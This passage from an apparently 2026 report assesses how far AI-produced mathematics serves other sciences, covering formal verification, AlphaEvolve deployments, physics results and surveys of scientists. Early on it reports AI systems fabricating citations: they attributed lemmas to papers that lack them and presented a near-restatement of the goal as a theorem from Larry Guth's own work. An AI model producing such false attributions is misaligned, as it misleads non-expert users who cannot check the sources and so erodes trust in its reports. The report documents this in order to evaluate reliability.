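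Showing that the claim holds for some other value of p requires a proof that covers every possible set of weights. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness each offered a proof for all p up to ⅓. Each relied on two lemmas that it attributed to published papers that did not contain them. The referees found a counterexample to one of the UCLA harness's lemmas. They also noted that a slightly weaker form of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would settle an open conjecture.

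On a geometry problem from Larry Guth of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and falsely attributed it to one of Guth's own papers. Guth would notice the error at once, but a chemist who had asked for the result would see a short, tidy argument citing a leading expert.

Asking the system not to answer when it is unsure does not reliably prevent wrong answers. In October, Anthropic's entry, Siege, declined five of the ten problems, but only three of its five answers were scored as correct (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026).

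AI systems are also not always reliable at checking each other's ordinary written proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system, based on Nvidia's Nemotron models, that won a gold medal at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. Two separate AI evaluations gave it credit for its proofs on problems 3 and 6, but the official graders gave each of those proofs only one point out of seven. They gave full marks to the other four.

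That leaves human experts to check the solutions, and they are scarce. In June, First Proof assigned two or three experts to each solution. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, one of the organizers, told Harvard FAS that a main finding was "how hard it is to check these solutions". At $5 for a correct answer, a proof costs far less than the referee's time to check it.

### What a proof assistant guarantees

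A complete Lean proof removes most of this work, because readers no longer have to trust its author. The keyword "sorry" lets an author leave a gap in a Lean proof and fill it later, so readers first check that no "sorry" remains. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that the files for the August results contain none.

Formalizing a proof used to be impractical for most results. *Formalization of Erdős problems* reports that Bloom and Bhavik Mehta took from January to July 2022 to formalize Bloom's solution of one Erdős problem. Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem was a far larger job and took 11 days. It translated and completed mathematics that people had already published, so it is evidence about how much work it takes to check a proof, not about the ability to find one.

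The main remaining risk, as in Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem, is that the formal statement doesn't mean what the user thinks. Imagine an engineer who wants a guarantee that a control program keeps a heater's power, P, constant. An AI system returns a valid proof of this:

```
theorem steady (t : ℝ) : deriv P t = 0
```

According to this line, the rate of change of P is zero at every time t. In ordinary calculus, that would mean the power never changes. But Lean requires every function to return a value for every input, so its library Mathlib sets the rate of change to zero wherever it doesn't exist. Suppose a heater's power stays at 20 watts until noon, then jumps to 90 and stays there. The rate of change is zero before and after noon, and Mathlib also returns zero at noon, where the rate doesn't exist. The theorem is therefore true of this heater even though its power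 changes.

A Lean expert would add the condition that P is differentiable, meaning it has a rate of change at every moment, which rules out the jump. The engineer could easily miss the problem because the line looks just like the textbook version. The convention that makes it wrong is in the library's definitions, and Lean reports no error because the line is valid Lean. One precaution is to also ask the AI system to prove consequences that should follow. If she had asked it to prove that the power at one o'clock equals the power at eleven, it would have failed.

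Specialists make such mistakes too. Google DeepMind maintains a library of open conjectures written in Lean and, on its Reservoir page, *Formal Conjectures*, invites users to report and fix incorrect formalizations. Reservoir also lists a corrected edition of miniF2F, a standard set of contest problems for testing AI provers. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came with about 230,000 lines of Lean, and mathematicians disputed whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one. Leech and colleagues report that four days after the October release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

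Reading a statement is much less work than refereeing a proof, and a field that reuses the same few definitions would need to check them only once. But the checking requires someone who knows both Lean and the field, and few laboratories employ such a person.

### Which mathematics is cheap and dependable

The most dependable AI mathematics is a Lean proof of a statement that experts have already vetted. Counterexamples can be just as dependable when a reader can check them by calculation, as with the three weights of ⅓. They made up 78 of the 372 October results. Ordinary written proofs are even cheaper, but for now a user should treat them as promising drafts. They tend to be best when a similar result already exists. In June, three systems solved a problem about paper Möbius strips by adapting an earlier proof by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, mostly without properly crediting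 him.

Researchers have much less evidence about the earlier stages of mathematics. *First Proof* (2026) states that its problems test only the final and best-specified stage of research, when the question and the framework are already settled. In June, Abouzaid and colleagues added that they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions, which they consider at least as important as proofs. Sucharit Sarkar, who contributed one of the problems, explained that its novelty was in defining a new geometric object, and that the object's properties were fairly easy to work out for anyone who understood the definition. The AI systems received the definition as part of the question, so the problem did not test whether they could devise it.

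Other sciences often need help defining the problem to be solved. Suppose 90 people live at one end of a 20-kilometer road and 10 at the other, and the district can afford one ambulance station. Building it beside the 90 minimizes the average distance, at 2 kilometers, but leaves ten people 20 kilometers away. Building it in the middle minimizes the longest distance, putting everyone 10 kilometers away. An AI system could prove in Lean, for a few cents, that either site is optimal by its own definition, but the district would still have to choose the definition.

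## Cases where AI-produced mathematics was used outside mathematics

The best-documented uses of AI mathematics outside mathematics are algorithms, which save measurable amounts of computing, storage and travel at Google and some of its customers. Theoretical physicists have also built on at least one formula that an AI system found and proved. The few cases in biology, chemistry and medicine involve faster or more accurate software rather than new theorems. A less welcome practical use is finding attacks on cryptography, which AI systems have also done.

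### Algorithms at Google and its customers

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, improves programs by trial and error. A person supplies a working program and an evaluator, a second program that scores every new version. Google's Gemini models rewrite parts of the code, and the highest-scoring versions become the starting point for the next round. Google DeepMind (2025) recommended it for fields "where progress can be clearly and systematically measured", such as mathematics and computer science.

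Google first used AlphaEvolve on its own computers. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes one result, a short rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing resources. In a fleet of a million machines, that would be equivalent to adding 7,000. AlphaEvolve also made a matrix multiplication routine used to train Gemini 23% faster, though Google put the saving in total training time at about 1%. The two figures are consistent if the routine took up about 5% of training time.

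AlphaEvolve has also improved matrix multiplication in theory. The routine that sped up the training of an AI model came with no theorem, but *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, a paper from August 2026, lowers the proven upper limit on how quickly the work of multiplying two matrices must grow as they get larger. Methods of this kind, like Coppersmith and Winograd's, tend to be faster only for matrices too large to be practical, so the theorem will probably never speed up the training of an AI model.

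*AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's report on the system's first year, describes uses that had spread well beyond data centers. The table lists some with clear measurements.

| Where | What AlphaEvolve improved | Measured change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner, Google's database | Rules for reorganizing stored data | 20% less data written per request | In use |
| FM Logistic, a warehouse operator | Routes through a warehouse in Poland | 10.4% more efficient, saving 15,000 km a year | In use |
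| PacBio, a maker of DNA sequencers | Software that corrects sequencing errors | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | In use |
| Willow, Google's quantum processor | Circuits for simulating molecules | Errors 10 times lower | Laboratory experiments |
| Electricity grids | An AI model that plans power flows | Workable plans in 88% of cases, up from 14% | Simulation |

Google also put one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs into its next generation of AI chips, but gave no figure for the saving.

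People still have to decide what counts as better. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes how the Dutch retailer Coolblue used AlphaEvolve to improve its sales forecasts by about 5%. Coolblue's evaluator combined accuracy over the first seven days with accuracy over all 28, and penalized forecasts that were too low because the shop would run out of stock. Someone had to know the business to choose that rule. At JetBrains, which makes tools for programmers, engineers still set the benchmark, review the code and decide whether to release it.

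These algorithms count as AI mathematics, but most are useful in only one place. A rule tuned to Google's data centers does nothing for a hospital's computers, and FM Logistic has no reason to give its routes to competitors. But Google sells everyone the service that finds these algorithms, which fits the modest version of the infrastructure claim well, at least for problems that a computer can score.

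### Biology, chemistry and medicine

PacBio's result is the most convincing one in biology. Its sequencers read each stretch of DNA several times, and software combines the readings into one sequence. AlphaEvolve improved that software, reducing mistakes in identifying genetic variants by about 30%. A PacBio director says the better data might let researchers discover mutations that cause disease. Researchers would still have to collect samples from patients, find the mutation and show that it causes the disease.

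In chemistry, Schrödinger, which sells drug-discovery software, used AlphaEvolve to make its models of the forces between atoms about four times as fast. The company's technical lead says that customers can screen molecules "in days rather than months". A fourfold speedup alone would cut three months to about three weeks, so the rest of the claimed gain must come from something else. Chemists then have to make and test the promising molecules.

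Hong Qin's laboratory at Old Dominion University in Virginia used AlphaEvolve to search for programs that model how death rates rise with age. After about 500 attempts, it rediscovered the Kannisto model, which demographers published in the 1990s. This was a respectable test of the method, but it gave biologists no new formula. Graffiti, a conjecture-making program from the 1980s, went further. Burtsev and colleagues say it found patterns in networks that later proved useful in chemistry, where a molecule can be treated as a network of atoms.

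None of these cases includes a report of AI mathematics changing a drug, diagnosis or treatment. Drug development takes long enough that a result from 2025 could hardly have reached patients yet. The lack of such reports is therefore weak evidence against the strong version of the claim, but the cases don't yet support it either.

### A formula that other physicists used

Physicists use amplitudes to calculate how likely particles are to interact in a particular way. Gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, can spin in one of two directions relative to their motion, which physicists label plus and minus. Physicists had a standard argument that if one gluon is minus and three or more are plus, the amplitude is zero in the simplest approximation. Alfredo Guevara, David Skinner and Andrew Strominger suspected a gap in that argument. The argument fails when the particles' momenta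 line up in a special way, which is possible in a hypothetical spacetime with two dimensions of time and two of space.

Guevara worked out expressions for the missing amplitudes, but they were extremely complicated. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a simple formula, and an internal OpenAI model proved it after running for 12 hours. The physicists spent a week checking it by hand before releasing *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026).

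The case of four gluons is easy to draw. Each gluon has a momentum that can be pictured as an arrow in a plane. Because the momenta add up to zero, the four arrows laid end to end form a closed figure with four sides. Apart from factors common to all the cases, the amplitude is

```
A = ½ (s₁₂ s₃₄ + s₂₃ s₄₁)
```

where s₁₂ is +1 if the path turns left between arrows 1 and 2, and −1 if it turns right. A square turns the same way at every corner, so A is 1. An arrowhead shape turns the other way at one corner, so A is 0. For a bow tie, whose sides cross, A is −1.

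Other physicists soon used the result. Brandhuber, Pichini and colleagues extended it to a more symmetrical theory in *N = 4 single-minus superamplitudes and dual superconformal symmetry* (March 2026) and proved that one of that theory's hidden symmetries still holds. They did most of the calculations with Anthropic's Claude and confirmed all of them themselves. *Self-Dual Yang-Mills in AdS₄* (August 2026) obtained the four-gluon formula from a separate calculation in curved space.

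This is a real case of transfer from AI, but only to specialists who study the same equations. The amplitudes are still zero in ordinary spacetime, so no particle collider will measure them. Brandhuber and colleagues defend the subject as a way to understand the theory, whether or not it helps predict collisions. That seems fair, since theorists have learned a good deal from other amplitudes that don't exist in ordinary spacetime.

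OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro, given the gluon paper, worked out the equivalent result for gravity and drafted much of the next paper. The physicists then spent most of their time confirming the result and writing it up. Few physicists write their arguments in Lean, and *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) observes that a human reviewer usually checks physics derivations written in ordinary language.

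### How much physics is calculation

The gluon formula is no longer exceptional. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bangalore, and his colleagues collected 50 calculations that physicists had finished but never published, each of which would take a leading specialist about a day. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *数学已被AI攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra first scored nearly 90%. When the organizers showed it the official solutions to the problems it had missed, it still marked several of them as wrong. The physicists rechecked those solutions, found their own mistakes, and raised its score to 49 out of 50. Each answer cost less than $3, according to 虎嗅网's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026).

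Longer calculations are affordable too. Anthropic used Claude to solve, for about $1,000, one of the outstanding problems in particle theory named by the blogger 4gravitons, who used to work in the field. The problem involved the ninth in a series of corrections to an amplitude, each much harder to calculate than the last. Anthropic paid 4gravitons to write about the result. *It Got to My Field* (4gravitons, 2026) calls it a significant next step but explains that physicists had already published a clear recipe for it. Another group obtained most of the same result at about the same time with much less help from AI.

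AI also helps physicists find mathematics that already exists. Alex Lupsasca, who worked on the gluon formula, got stuck on an equation for the magnetic field around a pulsar, a spinning dead star. The Harvard Gazette reports that ChatGPT solved it in 11 minutes using an identity from an obscure 1950s Norwegian journal, though its answer contained a typo.

### The Navier–Stokes theorem and real fluids

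The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) to a moving fluid. Engineers and meteorologists use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a fluid that starts moving smoothly always continues to move smoothly, or whether its speed can become infinite in finite time.

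OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest and, under an outside force, forms a vortex that spirals inward and stretches until its speed grows without limit. The force stays smooth and the energy stays finite throughout. Clay's official statement allows such a force in a disproof, so this settles the prize problem, though not the question of what a fluid does with no outside force.

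Simple arithmetic shows how a fluid could reach infinite speed with finite energy. Suppose a round region of fast-moving fluid shrinks to half its width while its speed doubles. Its volume falls to an eighth and the energy in each liter rises fourfold, so the region holds half as much energy. If this takes one second, and each repetition takes a quarter as long as the one before, then infinitely many repetitions take 1⅓ seconds. The difficult part was showing that the equations allow something of this kind without an infinite push from outside.

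About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), while 4gravitons gives $15 million. The approach drew heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid who had already built singularities out of infinitely many layers of smooth flow, but with a force that was not smooth enough for the prize.

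The theorem won't necessarily improve weather forecasts, because it concerns an idealized fluid. The equations treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, whereas air and water consist of molecules. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the theorem therefore has no immediate practical consequences. The theorem also assumes that the fluid has constant density. Air compresses noticeably at speeds well below the speed of sound, about 340 meters per second, so it stops obeying these equations long before its speed becomes infinite.

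Weather forecasts wouldn't show the vortex anyway, because a global forecasting program divides the atmosphere into cells that are typically several kilometers wide and can't represent anything much smaller. Forecast errors come mostly from incomplete measurements of today's weather and rough approximations of clouds and turbulence. Aircraft designers also use approximations, then check them in wind tunnels and test flights. Freiberger (2026), in *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?*, reassures readers that planes won't fall out of the sky, since engineers have long had ways of working with equations they can't solve exactly.

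The theorem may still be useful. Engineers sometimes test simulation software by choosing a flow, calculating the force that would produce it, and checking whether the software reproduces the flow. A flow that becomes infinitely fast would be a very demanding test. The methods behind the proof might also help with other equations. But people could already test software and work on other equations without the theorem. Similarly, physicists built experimental fusion reactors for decades before Google's Gemini helped overturn a 59-year-old conjecture about their magnetic fields, which Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI just found new solutions for magnetic fields in fusion reactors*.

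### Proofs about software and circuits

The best-known verified program predates modern AI and shows how much labor such work used to take. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires, assuming that the compiler and hardware work correctly. The program had about 8,700 lines of C code and the proof about 200,000 lines. The proof took roughly 11 person-years, plus another nine for the tools and methods behind it. It uncovered 144 defects that earlier use of the program had missed.

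Writing a proof as long as the one by Klein's team is no longer the main obstacle. Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem was about 65 times as long and took 11 days. But Klein's team also had to write a specification of nearly 5,000 lines, more than half the length of the program, and decide whether it described the system they wanted.

AI has made the most progress where the specification is obvious. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (November 2026), announced quantum algorithms for modeling fusion, chemical reactions and enzymes. Teams of Gemini agents designed the circuits and proved in Lean that the circuits work. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind's AI Agents Just Made Quantum Algorithms Up to 290 Times Cheaper*, reports that one routine, which finds an angle from its sine, now needs less than a 290th of the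 computing resources of the best earlier version. Everyone agrees on what that routine should compute, so there is little room to misunderstand what was proved.

The saving is still theoretical, because the algorithms need error-corrected quantum computers, which engineers are still developing. It also applies to only one part of a larger calculation.

Verifying ordinary chips is a more immediate use. In 1994 Intel found that its Pentium processor sometimes divided numbers incorrectly because a lookup table lacked five entries, and replacing the chips cost it $475 million. Chipmakers then began using proof tools on their arithmetic circuits, where the specification is again clear. Axiom's verification of the circuit suggests that AI can extend this work to designs that standard checkers can't verify, but it provides little evidence about the cost of verifying a whole chip.

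### Solving equations and finding them

Axios' *AI is changing math* quotes Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that "many aspects of science are a combination of engineering plus mathematics". Brown expected AI models to become once-in-a-generation scientists in key fields within a year. The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) disagrees. In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, he argues that mathematics, like chess, has formal rules that a machine can apply step by step, whereas other sciences depend on experiments whose results nobody can work out in advance. Scientists usually have to observe things such as mountains or societies before they can try to explain them, because nobody could derive their existence from axioms.

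The work of the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier partly supports this argument and partly counts against it. Astronomers had known since the 1820s that Uranus was straying from its calculated path. Le Verrier assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 he calculated where to look. Observers in Berlin found Neptune there on the first night, so mathematics can reveal a thing before anyone has knowingly observed it. But in 1859 he explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit the same way, and astronomers searched for decades for a planet that does not exist. Newton's equations were slightly wrong so close to the Sun, and Albert Einstein corrected them in 1915.

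Le Verrier's mathematics was sound both when he predicted Neptune and when he predicted a nonexistent planet inside Mercury's orbit. He needed telescopes, not better mathematics, to tell the two cases apart. An AI system that solved Newton's equations perfectly would have made the same mistake about Mercury unless it also questioned the equations.

AI can also look for equations, as AlphaEvolve did with death rates, so Frank's line between mathematics and the rest of science is not a fixed limit on AI. But AlphaEvolve needed data that people had spent years collecting. Quantum gravity lacks such data because the machines that could observe its effects are far beyond present technology. 虎嗅网 points out that an AI system might produce a consistent theory that nobody could test.

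Dutykh, who works on water waves and numerical methods, expects AI to give applied mathematics a major boost. He argues that his field has already been through a similar change. Until the 1950s, "computers" were people who did calculations. Electronic machines took over their jobs, but some of these people became the first programmers, and the field moved from doing arithmetic to designing algorithms. He thinks applied mathematicians have less to fear than pure ones, because a machine that solves one of their problems brings them closer to their goal.

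Weather forecasting supports his optimism. In the 1910s the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson spent weeks calculating a six-hour forecast by hand, and got it badly wrong. Meteorologists already had most of the equations they needed, but not the computing power or good enough data. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, produced the first successful numerical forecasts in 1950. Faster calculation was extremely valuable, although forecasters also needed weather balloons and later satellites.

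Dutykh's and Frank's views are closer than they seem. Dutykh expects the boost only if his colleagues keep to their usual standards of verification and validation, and in his field validation means comparing a program's answers with measurements. Frank thinks most of science gets done in that step. They differ on how many problems resemble weather forecasting in 1920, with known equations and too little calculation, and how many resemble Mercury's orbit. Engineering and much of physics have many problems of the first kind. Cell biology probably has more of the second, which is consistent with how few cases it has so far.

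### Unreported failures and late successes

Companies rarely publish their failures. Google's July announcement lists 16 organizations that used AlphaEvolve, five of them without a precise figure for the improvement, and does not give the number that tried it and gave up. These results are excellent if only 20 organizations tried it, but if 2,000 did, most of them may have gained nothing. OpenAI gave the number of problems it attempted in October, which makes its theorems easier to judge than Google's applications.

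Picking the best of many programs can also exaggerate a gain. The payments company Klarna tested nearly 6,000 programs while doubling the speed at which it trains one of its AI models. If 6,000 programs were equally good but random variation typically moved each score by 1%, the best score would be about 3.7% above average by luck alone. Klarna's gain is far too large to explain this way. An improvement of a few percent in a company's forecasts is less certain until the company has tested it on new data.

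Most reports also don't compare AI with what people could have done without it. FM Logistic improved on routes it had already optimized. This is a fair comparison with its old system, but it doesn't show what a good engineer could have done with the same time and money. The nine-loop calculation is unusual because another group happened to be working on it, and without that group Claude's contribution would have looked larger.

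Case reports can also miss benefits that take decades to appear. The control theorist Eduardo Sontag, in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that useful abstractions often precede their applications by decades, and that general relativity relied on geometry that nobody had developed for that purpose. He therefore wants AI systems to build a stock of theorems before anyone needs them. If he is right, the most important application of the October results might not appear until the 2040s. Google could provide better evidence much sooner by publishing how many customers have tried AlphaEvolve and how many still use what it found.

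## What surveys and usage data say about demand from other scientists

In surveys, scientists outside mathematics mostly report a shortage of experiments, data and time to check results. This is only weak evidence against the claim that they need more mathematics, because the main findings don't separate mathematics from scientists' other work, and better mathematics can sometimes ease a shortage of experiments. Records of how scientists use AI are less informative, because they mainly show what AI is good at.

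### More hypotheses than scientists can test

*AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection.

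A laboratory's backlog grows when ideas arrive faster than it can test them. If it has ten ideas a month and can test eight, the backlog grows by two a month. If AI raises those numbers to 14 and nine, the backlog grows by five a month, even though the laboratory is testing more. The survey therefore fits the weak-link models. A theorem would shorten the backlog if it saved experiments, but would lengthen it if it only suggested new hypotheses.

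The scientists came from online panels, which may include too many frequent AI users. These users probably generate hypotheses faster, so the 41% may be too high for scientists in general. The question about bottlenecks was about which direction they had moved, so a biologist whose main delay had moved from choosing a hypothesis to analyzing the results could truthfully answer "downstream" even if her new problem was mathematical.

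The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves, and people can be badly wrong about how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by 19%. Today's tools are much better, but it is still hard to guess how long a task would have taken without them.

The survey does show one need that formal mathematics might help meet, which is checking AI output. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of those who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. For someone who saves seven hours a week, a quarter is an hour and three-quarters. A proof assistant could take over some of this work when the output is a derivation or a program with a clear specification. It can't check a predicted protein function, which, as Codreanu pointed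 out, somebody has to test in a living system.

### What scientists ask AI to do

Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyzed 207,049 research sessions with the company's products from August and September, all on personal plans. An AI classifier labeled each session by field and task. The table compares the sessions with estimates of how researchers divide their research time, which excludes teaching, refereeing and similar duties. The figures come from a detailed Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (박정환 2026). Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool.

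| Activity | Research time | Claude sessions | Claude Code sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |

The time estimates help bound the share of research that mathematics could speed up. In the ten-month project used earlier to illustrate the economic models, mathematics took an assumed 10% of the time. If data analysis takes 27.6% of the time, the same arithmetic implies that making it instantaneous would raise output by about 38%. Most data analysis applies existing statistics, so the part that needs a new theorem is probably much smaller. This isn't a strict limit, because some theoretical work falls under other activities and the estimates come from a dataset that researchers built with a language model.

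Heavy use of AI for a task doesn't show that the task is a bottleneck. Anthropic also surveyed 528 researchers, who rated generating ideas and gathering data as the most important activities, yet Claude was used relatively little for either. Use depended more on how well AI should in theory be able to do a task. The top fifth of tasks by that measure got two to four times as much use as their share of research time would suggest, while the bottom fifth, which includes most physical work, got almost none.

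The same problem affects comparisons between fields. Mathematicians, statisticians and computer scientists use Claude more than expected from their numbers, and chemists and medical researchers use it less. This could mean that formal fields need AI more, or only that AI is better at their work. The classifier also adds some uncertainty, since it identified the field correctly in 83% of 5,000 artificial test transcripts and the exact task in 69%.

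OpenAI's users behave somewhat differently from Claude's. In January 2026, Axios' *OpenAI wants to be a scientific research partner* reported that most scientists and engineers used ChatGPT for writing and communication, and the smallest share for analysis and calculations. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) later studied more than half a million messages from 1,819 academics on a special ChatGPT plan, and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. The companies classify activities differently and sell different tools, so we may learn little about scientists from the contrast with Claude's figures. But if the mix of uses varies this much between products, it is a poor measure of what science lacks.

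OpenAI's study also reports that 98% of the scientists it surveyed expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), 250 people answered a question about a hypothetical discovery that would take ten years without AI. All of them had already enrolled in a plan for using ChatGPT in research. They were optimistic about AI as a whole, and the reason they gave most often was that research tasks would go faster.

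### The rapid uptake among mathematicians

Mathematicians themselves have taken up AI quickly. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) covers all 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March 1 and August 20, 2026 on arXiv, a site where researchers share papers before publication. The share whose authors disclosed a substantive AI contribution rose from 1.39% in March to 7.3% in July and 14.09% in the first 20 days of August. A contribution counts as substantive if AI helped construct a proof, formulate a problem, formalize or verify a result, or do similar research work. Language editing, literature searches and coding don't count.

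Jin and colleagues had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, read the papers, answer a questionnaire about what the authors disclosed, and support its answers with quotations. Volunteers were still checking a sample by hand when the study appeared, and some errors are easy to find. The study lists the 50 oldest open problems that papers with substantive AI use reportedly resolved, and the first is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, which Trygve Nagell proved in 1948. The paper credited with resolving it probably formalized a known proof. Such errors make the count of solved problems doubtful, but they matter less for the trend, which depends on whether authors mentioned AI.

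A change in disclosure could produce a similar trend. If AI had contributed substantively to 20% of papers throughout, and the share of those papers disclosing it had risen from 7% in March to 70% in August, the measured share would have risen from 1.4% to 14% with no change in use. Authors were under some pressure to disclose, since arXiv has a policy on AI use, and in June a group of scholars issued the Leiden Declaration, which called for transparency. Rules can also discourage disclosure if authors fear that an honest answer will lose them credit.

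The mix of disclosures suggests that much of the growth is real. Among papers that disclosed any AI use, the share reporting a substantive contribution rose from 29% in March to 58% in August. A general increase in candor would have raised reports of language editing along with reports of proofs, leaving the mix about the same. Authors might have become more candid specifically about proofs, but better models are a simpler explanation.

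For other sciences, the differences between branches of mathematics matter more than the total. The table gives figures for the whole period.

| Branch | Papers | Any disclosed AI use | Substantive AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 3,382 | 20.3% | 11.7% |
| Number theory | 1,698 | 12.7% | 8.0% |
| Statistics theory | 785 | 11.7% | 5.4% |
| Optimization and control | 2,554 | 8.8% | 2.9% |
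| Partial differential equations | 3,035 | 5.5% | 2.2% |
| Mathematical physics | 817 | 5.9% | 2.1% |
| Numerical analysis | 2,195 | 8.3% | 1.9% |

The bottom four branches, which supply much of the mathematics that engineers and physicists use, had a combined substantive rate of 2.3%. Growth was fastest in the branches with the fewest outside users. Of the 50 oldest resolved problems, 14 are connected with Paul Erdős and only two are labeled as numerical analysis.

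Part of this gap comes from the definitions. Jin and colleagues count help with code as non-substantive, but numerical analysts design methods for computers, so a program may be their main result. Combinatorics also has many short, self-contained questions that suit AI. The gap may have narrowed since the count ended, because OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came later, in September.

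Comparing AI use in mathematics with AI use in biology or economics is harder. Jin and colleagues note that the large studies of AI use across the sciences mostly look for signs of AI in the wording of papers, or use other broad measures. A study of wording could count a biologist who had AI polish her English but miss a mathematician who took a proof from AI and wrote it up himself.

### More code, but fewer extra products

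AI can make an early stage of work much more productive without increasing final output or use as much. In a study of software that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

The weak-link formula can reproduce the first two numbers. If coding was originally about 36% of the work of producing a release, and nothing else got faster, a 180% rise in coding (2.8 times as much) would raise output by 30%. This is only a rough check because 180% is the top of a range, but 36% is a believable share. The rest of the work includes deciding what to build, reviewing and testing the code, and fitting it into an existing product.

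In mathematics, proofs roughly correspond to code, published and explained results to releases, and use by other fields to downloads. Going from a proof to a published result is fairly similar to going from code to a release, because somebody has to choose a proof worth publishing, connect it with earlier work and explain it. Lean can shorten the checking more than most programmers' tools can, so the loss at this step may be smaller in mathematics.

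Downloads are a less useful guide. People have limited time for apps, and a good new one often takes users from an old one, so total downloads can stay flat while software improves. A better algorithm can also spread without users choosing to download it, as when developers add it to a library such as LAPACK. But most software companies at least try to build something customers want, while mathematicians often choose problems that interest them, which would make the gap between production and outside use wider in mathematics than in software.

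### Needs that scientists may not recognize

A survey of bottlenecks can miss a need for mathematics, because scientists describe a delay by what they are waiting for. Before Dorfman proposed pooling blood samples, army doctors would probably have blamed slow syphilis testing on a lack of laboratory capacity rather than a lack of mathematics. Some of the 41% with growing backlogs may also need mathematics without knowing it.

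A mathematician or physicist can also offer a correct result that nobody needed. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes BootLoops, a toolkit for exact calculations that the physicist Matthew Schwartz built with Claude. Claude found that similar calculations occur in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. At first, many of these connections were correct but scientifically unremarkable, so Schwartz worked with specialists to steer the toolkit toward questions that matter in their fields. This admission is more persuasive because it appeared on the website of Anthropic, which makes Claude. Schwartz's experience suggests that even fields with suitable equations need someone to match the mathematics to a question.

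Data can also reduce the need for new mathematics. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that the clearest AI breakthroughs in science have come in fields with good existing data, rather than fields with the most sophisticated mathematical models. One of its examples is Aardvark Weather, an AI system that replaced the whole sequence of calculations in a conventional forecast. But Aardvark learned partly from records of past weather that physics-based models had helped to reconstruct, so it still depended on the older mathematics.

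None of the headline findings from these surveys shows how often missing mathematics holds up a project. A better survey would recruit scientists whether or not they use AI and ask each one what delayed their last project, and for how long. Mathematicians and specialists in each field would then examine a sample of the delays to find any that a known result, a new algorithm or a new theorem could have shortened. If the mathematics that would have helped was mostly already known, scientists would benefit more from better search than from more proofs.

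## Objections from mathematicians and the replies

Mathematicians have made four main objections to AI mathematics. Two count against it as infrastructure: companies may steer research toward problems that machines can solve, and knowledge may decay if nobody pays people to maintain it. The other two, about understanding and who decides what matters, mostly concern harm to the profession. Harm to the profession is a separate question from harm to infrastructure because, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* puts it, the advancement of mathematics and the survival of mathematicians "may diverge".

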